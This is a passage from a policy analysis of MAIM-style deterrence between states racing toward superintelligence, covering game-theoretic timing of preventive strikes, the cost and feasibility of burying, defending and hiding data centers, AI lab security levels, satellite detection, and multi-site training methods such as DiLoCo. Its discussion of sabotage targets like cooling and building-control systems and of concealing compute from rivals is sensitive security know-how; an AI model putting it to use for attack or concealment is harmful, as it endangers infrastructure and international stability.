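In these models, the rising state has an interest in keeping the peace while its power grows, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*. They also note that weak but rising states have gone to war, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War, so the prediction does not always hold. For AI, it suggests that an early attack is more likely to come from the state that is falling behind. Mueller adds that a state that had already built AGI might attack to preserve its lead.

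*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem more worrying. A state that gained a superintelligence would quickly become much more powerful and could break almost any promise it had made before then.

Powell (2006) shows that one mechanism underlies the commitment problems Fearon identified in preventive war, preemptive attack, and disputes over things that alter bargaining power. A dispute over burying a data center is of the last kind, because a rival that agrees to the burial in return for inspections gives up part of the leverage it would need to make sure the inspections continue.

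### A timing example

The commitment problem applies to a single decision about when to attack. Suppose a government thinks its rival's AI project has a 0.5 chance of leading to domination, which would be a loss of 100 for the government. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 50. If it attacks, it loses 20 in money, diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation, whether or not the attack works. The attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if the project is exposed and 0.2 if it is hardened, and success removes the danger.

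The expected loss from attacking is therefore 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 for an exposed project and 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 for a hardened one.

The government can also wait. If it does, the danger has a 0.3 chance of passing, perhaps because the project fails or the two states reach an agreement. If the danger doesn't pass, the government chooses whichever course is better at that point.

| Condition of the project | Loss from attacking | Loss from holding off | Better choice |
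|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, and will stay exposed | 30 | 0.7 × 30 = 21 | Wait |
| Exposed, with hardening under way | 30 | 0.7 × 50 = 35 | Attack |
| Hardened, and the danger has not passed | 60 | 50 | Tolerate it |

If the project will stay exposed, the government does better to wait, because it can attack later on the same terms and might never need to. Once hardening is under way, waiting means losing that option. By the time the government knows whether the danger has passed, its loss would be 60 from attacking and 50 from tolerating the project, so it would tolerate it. Attacking now is better because it brings a loss of 30, compared with an expected loss of 35 from waiting.

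The data center is just as easy to hit in the first row as in the second. Exposure makes an early attack possible, but the attack becomes worthwhile because the government expects that exposure to end. A fully hardened data center is also safe from this government. The dangerous period is the transition, which any plan to make AI projects more resilient has to get through. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes one such plan.

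If the builder abandoned the fortification, the government's loss would fall from 30 to 21, and the builder would probably keep its data center. Both would be better off, but the bargain fails in the way Fearon described, because the builder could promise to stop and then continue in secret. The promise does not have to be completely reliable, however. If the government thinks the builder will cheat undetected with probability h, its expected loss from waiting is 21 + 14h. It would accept the promise if h were below about 0.64, because that loss would then be less than 30. Inspections that are far from perfect could therefore be enough to prevent this attack.

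### Which assumptions drive the result

The decision depends partly on the chance that the danger passes. If that chance were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the expected loss from waiting during the hardening would be 25, and the government would hold off. The decision switches from attacking to waiting at 0.4. A government that still expects diplomacy or technical failure to solve the problem therefore has much less reason to attack.

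The government's decision also depends on how much harm it expects from attacking. With the other numbers unchanged, it attacks during the transition only if that harm is below 25. If the original estimate of 20 left out a chance of more than 5% of a war as bad as domination, the total would exceed 25 and the government would wait. The rival probably has nuclear weapons, so a 5% chance of such a war is plausible for an open missile strike, but it seems much too high for a covert attempt to sabotage a training run.

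Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attacker loses something by trying. If the attack in the example carried a loss of 5, the government would lose 45 by attacking even the hardened project and 50 by tolerating it, so it would keep attacking after the hardening was complete. The third row of the table is therefore misleading for hackers, who lose little by trying repeatedly.

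The degree of hardening also matters, because the government attacks during construction only if it expects its chance of success to fall below about 0.54. Hardening that lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.6 would not provoke an attack, because attacking later would still be good enough. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's decision to advise only against drastic hardening. However, the government has to guess how much protection the finished work will provide, and may overestimate it.

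The most disputed number is the 0.5 chance of domination. If the chance is below 0.4, the government waits. Delaney's 70% estimate for China expecting near-total disempowerment would put a typical Chinese government well above that threshold. Fearon himself disagrees, arguing in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will probably not let a state disarm a nuclear-armed enemy or defend itself completely against one. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could not test the whole operation beforehand. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver its nuclear weapons in other ways, including smuggling. North Korea remains very dangerous to invade despite its tiny economy. Fearon concludes that the military advantages of getting AGI first do not justify preemptive attacks.

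If he is right and leaders know it, the chance of domination is too low to provoke the attack. But Mueller stresses that a rival's expectations about AGI affect stability more than the technology's actual progress does, and he advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He also thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy the research they hoped to steal.

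These beliefs will change over time, so it matters when a state starts to build. If it hardens its data centers while its rivals still put the chance of domination at 0.3, their expected loss is 26 if they attack and 21 if they wait, so they let it build. If their estimate rises to 0.5 after the work is finished, the hardened data centers are not worth attacking. Early hardening could therefore avoid the dangerous transition, but it would end most of the leverage on which MAIM depends. A state that waits to harden until its rivals are frightened would go through the dangerous transition and still lose that leverage.

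Mueller writes that a state cannot maximise both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He doubts that the United States could easily offer such vulnerability even if it wanted to, because its AI industry is large, has much redundancy and belongs to several private companies.

### The hair trigger

In the table, the government knows which row it is in, but Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that a real government would. They say the critical moment in a rival's AI development would be so hard to recognise that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

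Arnold explains in more detail why monitoring a rival's AI progress would go badly. Satellites and trade records can reveal chips and data centers, but progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data, which are much harder to detect. His example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to report in time, and research may be under way in many laboratories at once. Spying adds to the tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

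Arnold describes two kinds of mistake American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and trigger a sabotage plan when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late.

Fear of missing the last moment when an attack would still work has much the same effect as hardening. In the case of the project that will stay exposed, where waiting means a loss of 21, a government that thinks it might miss that moment faces the same calculation as it did with the builder's promise. It prefers to attack now once the chance of missing the moment exceeds about 0.64. A state that conceals its progress can therefore provoke an early attack even if it doesn't harden its data centers.

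Fear of false alarms, by contrast, discourages early attack. Suppose one in ten large AI build-ups is a real bid for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm for 80% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless build-ups. Only about 31% of their alarms would then be correct. Even if every real bid led to domination, a government that understood these odds would put the risk of domination below the 0.4 at which it attacks. Whether poor observation makes a government quick to attack therefore depends on whether its leaders fear missing a real threat more than attacking a harmless project. Arnold expects that they will when they believe the country's survival is at stake.

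Two claims in the RAND argument are also hard to reconcile. Mazarr does not find the threat of non-nuclear strikes credible, yet he maintains that it would keep both sides ready to attack at short notice. If leaders agreed that strikes were unlikely to succeed, they would have little reason to attack in a hurry. Both claims can be right only if leaders misjudge their chances, or if they try a limited attack that fails to stop the project but starts a war anyway, both of which are plausible.

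Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, and he reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no decisive defeat in sight. On that view, states would face no deadline for acting. Sarah Kreps, however, in her chapter of the collection, locates the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

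### When only missiles are left

Hardening can also change how a rival would attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence could come to depend on missiles alone as security against hacking and sabotage improves. Governments would probably protect the most advanced projects much better than laboratories do today, many copies of an AI could find and fix software weaknesses, and better surveillance could catch human saboteurs. The paper imagines a state that considers firing missiles at a data center to uphold deterrence because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI there. The state might make this mistake because the opponent has begun hiding its work.

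This could happen well before anyone achieves perfect security. The paper says it may be enough that some rivals lose the ability to sabotage the project, or that their cyberattacks do too little damage. It adds that highly damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. If so, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder may already be weaker than Hendrycks and his co-authors hope.

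The timing example suggests that losing the cyber option could lead a government either to launch a missile strike or to do nothing. Suppose the government loses 50 if the project continues. Launching a cyberattack adds a loss of 5 and stops the project with a probability of 0.6, so the expected loss is 25. A missile strike works with a probability of 0.8 but adds a larger loss, because it might start a war. If the strike adds 30, the expected loss is 40, so a government that can no longer hack the project would rather bomb it than tolerate it. If the strike adds 45, the expected loss is 55, and the government does nothing. In the second case, cyber-hardening has ended deterrence without making an attack more likely. The paper's concern is justified for governments that are desperate enough to use missiles but would have preferred a cyberattack.

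Those governments are safer if data centers remain vulnerable to sabotage by hackers than if they are vulnerable only to bombs. This is probably the best strategic argument for the proposal's advice that laboratories should not try to keep superpowers out. But a hacker who can spoil a training run may also be able to steal the weights.

### Whether the danger comes from the race or from MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to escalate early or by mistake. They even say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. For example, countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing the rivals' best models. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that critics have mistaken them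 for faults in MAIM.

The reply is convincing as a point about motives. In the timing example, the government attacks because it fears domination and is about to lose its chance to act, and it would have the same reasons if nobody had ever published a paper about MAIM. The remark about Russia restates the second row of the table. *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes racing, also lists preventive war among the risks of the race itself, particularly if states cannot credibly commit not to use AGI for domination. The paper leaves open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race brings the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

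The reply is less convincing about what the doctrine would add. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, so that governments can easily justify it at home and abroad. Attackers would then lose less by attacking. In the example, a government that would lose 28 by attacking during the transition holds off, but if more accepting norms reduce the loss to 22, it attacks. A public doctrine of sabotage also gives every data center owner a reason to start hardening, which begins the transition. And if states adopt Khoja's suggestion of threatening any large underground data center, their declared policy would make building one grounds for attack.

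Other parts of the proposal would make early attack less likely. Inspections reduce the risk of both missed threats and false alarms. Talks raise the chance that the danger passes. An agreement not to fortify, if both sides believe in it, keeps the government in the first row, where it waits. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, draws a related distinction between a threat to punish the violation of a well-defined safety standard and a preemptive strike made partly because no such standard exists. MAIM with agreed rules would be closer to the threat of punishment.

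So the reply succeeds for the full version of MAIM, compared with a race in which states have the same fears and no rules. It is much weaker for a partial version. Espionage is the main step a state can take alone to calm the situation, and the rival may resent it. The inspections, the talks and the agreement not to fortify all need the other side's consent, whereas a government can threaten sabotage at any time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to come first and to push states towards verification. If the threat does come first, data-center owners will have a reason to harden their sites before there is any agreement to stop them.

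## Engineering evidence on hardening and hiding data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against burying data centers, estimating that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center and that total spending would reach "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They cite no source for either estimate, but published figures on ordinary data centers allow a rough check of both.

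### How big the sites are

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the power of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, an Amazon and Anthropic site, as the largest in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The figures for the two sites cover only computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment bring a site's total to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as much, so New Carlisle might need about 1,240 MW at its peak. Microsoft's Fairwater site, the largest that Epoch AI expects, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

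The land area varies much more than the power. Epoch AI measured 0.39 square kilometres for the first Colossus site, 3.5 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and 11 for Meta's planned Hyperion. Most of this land lies outside the data halls. Abilene's main buildings cover about 0.36 square kilometres, a tenth of the campus, and only these would have to go underground to protect the chips.

### Burial in years and dollars

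An ordinary large data center takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wider range from Epoch AI's data, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Three to five times the Federation's estimate is 4.5 to 12.5 years. The 2025 paper also describes the delay as "several additional years", which fits the bottom of this range better than the top.

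If Abilene's main buildings were 10 metres high, housing them underground would mean removing about 3.6 million cubic metres of rock, or nearly 10 million tonnes. Spread over three years, the digging alone would fill about 300 trucks a day, each carrying 30 tonnes. A large mine can move rock at that rate, so the estimate supports a delay of years but not any particular multiple. A state could also avoid most of the digging by using an existing mine.

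The paper's cost figure depends heavily on the size of the project. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an ordinary AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of computing hardware, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Burying the data center would mainly raise the $12 billion portion.

| Size of site | Ordinary cost | Cost if burial triples construction | Construction multiple needed to reach $300 billion |
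|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, about today's largest | $38 billion | $62 billion | 23 |
| 2.26 GW, the largest expected by 2028 | $86 billion | $140 billion | 9 |
| 5 GW | $190 billion | $310 billion | 3 |

The paper's figure therefore looks much too high for a buried copy of today's largest site, but reasonable for one more than twice the size of Fairwater. A superpower could probably afford even the larger site. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP.

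Delay is a better argument against burying data centers than cost. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would grow twelvefold in the three extra years that burial might take. Planned sites suggest that the record will double about every 16 months until 2028, but even at that rate it would grow nearly fivefold in three years. A state would have to bury a site several times larger than any today, or accept that its site would be small compared with the largest ones by the time it opened.

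Hendrycks and his co-authors add that it would be prohibitively difficult to expand a buried site to hold ten times as many chips. Better chips would partly solve this problem. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, faster than the record for power has grown. Together the two trends imply that computing per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year. A buried site could therefore replace its chips and do ten times as much computing with the same power, but only after about six years.

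Existing underground data centers are a poor guide to building at this scale. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, describes them as an expensive niche, mostly in existing caves, mines and military shelters. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* mentions a 150,000-square-foot bunker in Kansas that three companies were competing to buy. Abilene's main buildings have about 26 times as much floor space. One builder had priced an underground data center with executive offices at $64 million. An ordinary 1 GW site costs about 600 times as much.

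### Getting the heat out

A site that draws a gigawatt also has to get rid of about a gigawatt of heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.26 million joules. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, so removing 1 GW by evaporation alone takes

1,000,000,000 / 2,260,000 ≈ 440 kg of water a second

or about 38,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill 15 Olympic swimming pools. At New Carlisle's estimated peak of 1,240 MW, the figure would be about 47,000 tonnes.

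A site can use much less water by blowing air over its cooling equipment, but it needs more fans and electricity. Either way, much of the equipment has to be outdoors. Epoch AI studied a Google data center where seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, could together remove about 210 MW of heat. New Carlisle would need around 40 such towers.

A 1 GW data center sealed in a bunker during a crisis would have to store its heat inside, so it could run for only hours, or perhaps a few days with an enormous reservoir. Warming a kilogram of water by 30°C absorbs about 126,000 joules, so storing the heat from 1 GW would take nearly 8 tonnes of cold water a second. One day's supply would fill a cube 88 metres on each side. Rock conducts heat too slowly to replace the water. An underground site beside the sea could use seawater for cooling, as the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway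 does with water from a fjord, but it would still depend on pipes to the outside.

Burial therefore protects the chips much better than it protects the work they are doing. An attack on the surface equipment could stop a training run but leave intact the servers and networks, which make up about two-thirds of the site's cost. The owner could then resume once power and cooling were restored. In the earlier model, burial may reduce how much of the prize an attack destroys more than it reduces the chance that an attack interrupts the project, but this still weakens deterrence by denial.

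### Spare power and cooling

How soon the project could resume depends on spare equipment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that delivery times for transformers, which convert electricity from the grid to a usable voltage, have grown from under a year to more than four. The United States has only two plants that can make the large units the most important data centers need. An owner without spares could wait years for replacements, but one with spares in a protected warehouse might need only weeks or months to install them. Storing spares is cheap compared with burying a data center, and it shortens the delay that sabotage causes.

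Backup generation is harder to scale up. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so running a 1 GW site for a day takes about 6 million litres, or about 200 road tankers. According to Epoch AI, backup generators can often carry a data center's full load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. An owner can save its work and restart later, so it may see little reason to pay for enough generators to keep every chip running.

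Spare equipment protects against accidents, minor sabotage and a single attack on the power supply. It does not protect the chips if a missile hits the building, or the model if a hacker corrupts it. A rival that can attack repeatedly could also use up the spares.

### Air defence

Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can yet stop hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Published work on defending data centers against air attack consists mostly of policy arguments, with little engineering. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the United States to defend its most important clusters about as well as strategic ports and air bases. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, considered a drone attack plausible and said the country had no doctrine for defending such sites, most of which belong to private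 companies. Missile and drone attacks on data centers in the Middle East in 2026, discussed in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, have since shown that the threat is real.

A data center campus is compact, so one set of defences could cover it, but a major power could send many missiles. If the defences stop each missile with a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% when ten arrive and 96% when thirty arrive. One hit would not necessarily end the project, since Abilene, for example, is to have eight separate computing buildings. Air defence could therefore force a rival to launch a much larger attack. Such an attack might look like the start of a war, and the rival might be less willing to order it.

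Good defenses might be enough to stop a few drones or a terrorist group, but they don't protect a data center from hackers or insiders. A government also has to supply them, because a company cannot run its own missile batteries.

### Cybersecurity against states

In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels for AI developers, based on which attackers each level would probably stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 criminal gangs and insiders, and SL5 top-priority operations by the most capable states.

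Estimates of where developers stand on this scale differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says no company met SL3. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most frontier laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. The differences may partly reflect progress since mid-2025, but all three estimates are informed opinions because, as the FAR.AI speaker points out, nobody states these levels publicly.

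The estimates agree that developers could not keep out a leading intelligence service. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* calls developers' security "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that new AI data centers are not on track to do better. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach the company's Mythos Preview model. A state with the same access could presumably do more.

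SL5 would require developers to change nearly everything at once. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists necessary work on hardware, software, staff, facilities and security operations, and notes that leading laboratories can have billions of lines of code to secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites for training frontier models separately because they concentrate so much value and are targets for both states and sophisticated insiders.

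RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is much more optimistic about sites for inference, which means running already trained models. It proposes SL5 facilities for this purpose and says owners could build them now with proven technology. The design divides the system into isolated parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited outside connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access.

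Those restrictions would make frontier training very awkward, since researchers constantly change their code and move large amounts of data. An intelligence recursion would involve both inference and training. A fleet of AI researchers thinking about their successors is doing inference, which a facility like RAND's might protect. But the fleet also has to run experiments and train new models, which is hard to do with fixed software.

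A high security level also covers only part of what a saboteur might do, since a saboteur doesn't have to get the weights out, only stop the site from working properly. In the CyberScoop article, Grant Geyer, an executive at the security company Claroty, worries about the systems that control a building's cooling and doors, which owners replace slowly and often secure poorly. Claroty has a commercial interest in the problem, but the worry is sensible because a data center would overheat quickly without cooling.

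The 2025 paper is right that insiders and hackers threaten a buried project today. But by the paper's own multiples, a project begun in late 2026 would open in about 2031 at the earliest, and security may be much better by then. The paper's claim that rivals could sabotage the project during construction has firmer support, because the work would take years and rivals would probably see it.

### Finding a data center

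Large AI data centers are easy to spot mainly because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or a factory. Its researchers usually begin with a lead from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in a Mississippi county, they searched satellite images of the area for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site.

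The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead, but good for following construction. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Governments can use the same method on an unfriendly country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW, with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate draws on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment.

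Such estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling for another at the Fairwater site and calculated 1.5 GW, a figure it rejected only because the building was too small. Its database also covers just 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since the database leaves out most older and smaller sites. Intelligence agencies have spies, intercepted communications and better satellites. But the gap shows how much computing a serious public search can miss even when most owners aren't trying to hide it.

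Power connections can also help reveal a data center. In the United States, utilities and local governments publish a good deal about new substations and generators, and the utility in Memphis marked two of Colossus's substations on a satellite image. A secretive government would publish none of this. It could also put the chips in a factory that already used a lot of electricity, so that no new substation would reveal them.

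Chip sales can show roughly how much computing power a country has, which limits how much it could be hiding. They are less useful for showing where the chips went. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a requirement that sellers check their customers. Smuggled and domestically made chips make the totals less certain.

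A gigawatt data center looks very difficult to hide, because even a buried site would have to release its heat. A 50 MW site looks much easier to hide. Epoch AI notes that some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, although it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. A state could match New Carlisle's capacity with eleven sites of just under 100 MW each, but that would help only if developers could train one model across all of them.

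### What stays hidden inside a known building

Satellite images do not show the chips inside a data center, and Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site or how much of it that company is using. The owner may divide a site among many users. A site's power capacity indicates only the maximum amount of computing it could do.

Heat images can give limited evidence of what a data center is doing. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a cryptocurrency mine that, according to the satellite company SatVu, shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. The same technique should work on an AI data center, where it would show that the chips were busy. Chips are busy both when they answer customers' questions and when they run automated AI research, so the image would not show whether a state had crossed MAIM's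 main red line.

A state would struggle to hide its largest data center but could quite easily hide what would give rivals a reason to attack it. Rivals would need spies, intercepted communications or inspections to find that out, and better cybersecurity would limit what they could learn from the first two. Securing a laboratory against theft would therefore make it harder for rivals to sabotage the project and to tell whether they needed to.

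### What could change by 2030

Spare transformers, more cooling equipment and defences against drones are feasible within a few years, and none needs new technology. Developers could probably also reach SL3 or SL4 in that time and run some finished models at SL5. A state that started now would probably not finish burying a gigawatt site by 2030 unless it had a suitable mine, and it could not expect to hide one. Developers also look unlikely to reach SL5 for frontier training by then, and there is no good public evidence that air defence could protect a site from a determined attack by a major power.

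A smaller buried site is more realistic. A state might put 100 MW of chips in an existing mine for about $3.8 billion, plus the extra cost of working underground. Evaporative cooling could remove the heat using about 5,000 tonnes of water a day. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have the computing power of about 120,000 H100s. The first Colossus, one of the world's largest training clusters in 2025, had 200,000 chips.

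Such a site would be far too small to compete with the largest data centers at training, but it could run many copies of a model trained elsewhere. The state could train the model in an exposed data center, then move the weights into the mine and run the copies there as AI researchers. They would progress more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, and they would still need to train their successors somewhere. But part of the intelligence recursion would then be underground, so rivals that had planned to stop it after it began would have to act before the training run finished.

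## Training experiments: whether one model can be trained across many sites

Eleven smaller sites can replace a gigawatt data center only if developers can train one model across all of them. Most developers still prefer a single site, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. To train across several sites, a developer can build much faster links between them or have them exchange results less often. A rich company can do both, but people who pool their chips over the internet can only reduce how often they exchange results.

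### The communication problem

In the usual arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. At the end of every step, the groups average their calculated corrections, called gradients, so that their copies stay identical. No group can begin the next step until it has the average. This averaging is quick inside a data center. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, reports that chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers tens of gigabytes.

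Longer links are usually slower. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. An update to the whole model is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and takes 16 seconds to cross a link that carries 1 terabit a second. If the sites compute for 10 seconds and then exchange updates, each step takes 26 seconds instead of 10, so a 100-day training run would last 260 days. If they exchange updates only once every 500 steps, they lose 16 seconds for every 5,000 seconds of computing, or about 0.3%.

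This calculation ignores that chips can often compute while data is travelling and that developers can compress the updates, both of which would help. It also ignores the time signals take to cover the distance and the extra traffic that more sites create. A common method, in which sites pass updates round a ring, needs 1.75 times as much bandwidth with eight sites as with two. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that 500 steps without exchange between sites teach the model as much as 500 steps with constant exchange, which is not quite true.

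### Faster links between a company's own sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how a company could train one very large model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity near an existing power plant. Together they would draw 10 GW, about eight times New Carlisle's estimated peak.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. The sites exchange updates after every step over a 4,800 km fibre network that carries 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds and the signal takes another 24 to travel the distance, so the exchange adds less than 5% to the training time even if every chip sits idle during it. The network would cost about $410 million, less than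 1% of the cost of building the data centers. On the same network, the trillion-parameter update in the earlier example would take under 3 milliseconds to send.

The study is a calculation, and its result depends heavily on how much data the model can usefully process in each step. Epoch AI extrapolates from published research to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million. If the larger model were also limited to 63 million, each step would take only about 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would add nearly 80% to that. The company would then have to buy still more bandwidth or exchange updates less often.

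Companies have already split training across buildings and data centers, but they have disclosed few details. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings near one another, and that Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI doesn't report how much speed Nvidia lost. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that Google also trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, but how many it used and how far apart they were is unclear. In the same article, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centers.

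Companies still plan huge single sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that they intend to build several multi-gigawatt data centers by 2030, although Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. A single site is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, needs fewer permits and suits any future training method that requires more communication. The main reason to spread training across sites is to get more electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a single campus could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and a network of campuses 2 to 45 GW.

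A company might therefore disperse its training for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja treat drastic hardening as evidence of hostile intentions, but a rival could infer very little about the intentions of a company that builds its next data center wherever it can get power.

### Fewer exchanges

The best-known way to reduce communication comes from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper whose name is short for distributed low-communication training. The method works in rounds:

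1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, on its own share of the data.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, to find how far its training has moved the model.
4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared model. They also add some momentum, which means carrying on partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
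5. Every site takes the updated model and begins the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites finish the round with 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the shared weight becomes 0.92. If earlier rounds had also lowered this weight, momentum would lower it a little further.

Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips could train a model as well as ordinary methods while communicating 500 times less. Later work found that splitting training across more groups makes it less efficient. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that going from one group to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups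 would need about six times as much compute as one group to reach the same quality.

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still sends the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, while the chips continue training. It also compresses each number it sends to 4 bits. Epoch AI says these techniques together reduce the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism uses.

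The sites still had to keep pace with one another, so a slow or broken one could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system from Google that removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model to a central program, which merges them without waiting for groups that are late or offline. After a long failure, a group rejoins by copying a recent version of the model from another group.

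### What the experiments show

The published experiments either connect chips from separate owners over the ordinary internet or link a single company's own data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the problems such training poses for AI governance, makes the same distinction. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet run and compares it with earlier ones.

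| Run | Kind | Parameters | Where the chips were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups around the world | About 7 minutes of exchange after every 38 minutes of training |
| Consilience (first run) | Internet | 40 billion | Spread over the internet | About the score of random guessing on a standard knowledge test |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | Spread over the internet, open to anyone with suitable chips | Close to Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023 |
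| Google's test | One company | 12 billion | Eight groups in four US regions, using 2 to 5 gigabits a second | About as fast as at one site |

INTELLECT-1 lost about 16% of its time to communication. Covenant-72B had far more data to send and relied on compression. Its participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending only the largest changes, one in every 64, and saving the rest for later updates. Each change sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position. An update therefore came to about 2 gigabytes instead of 288.

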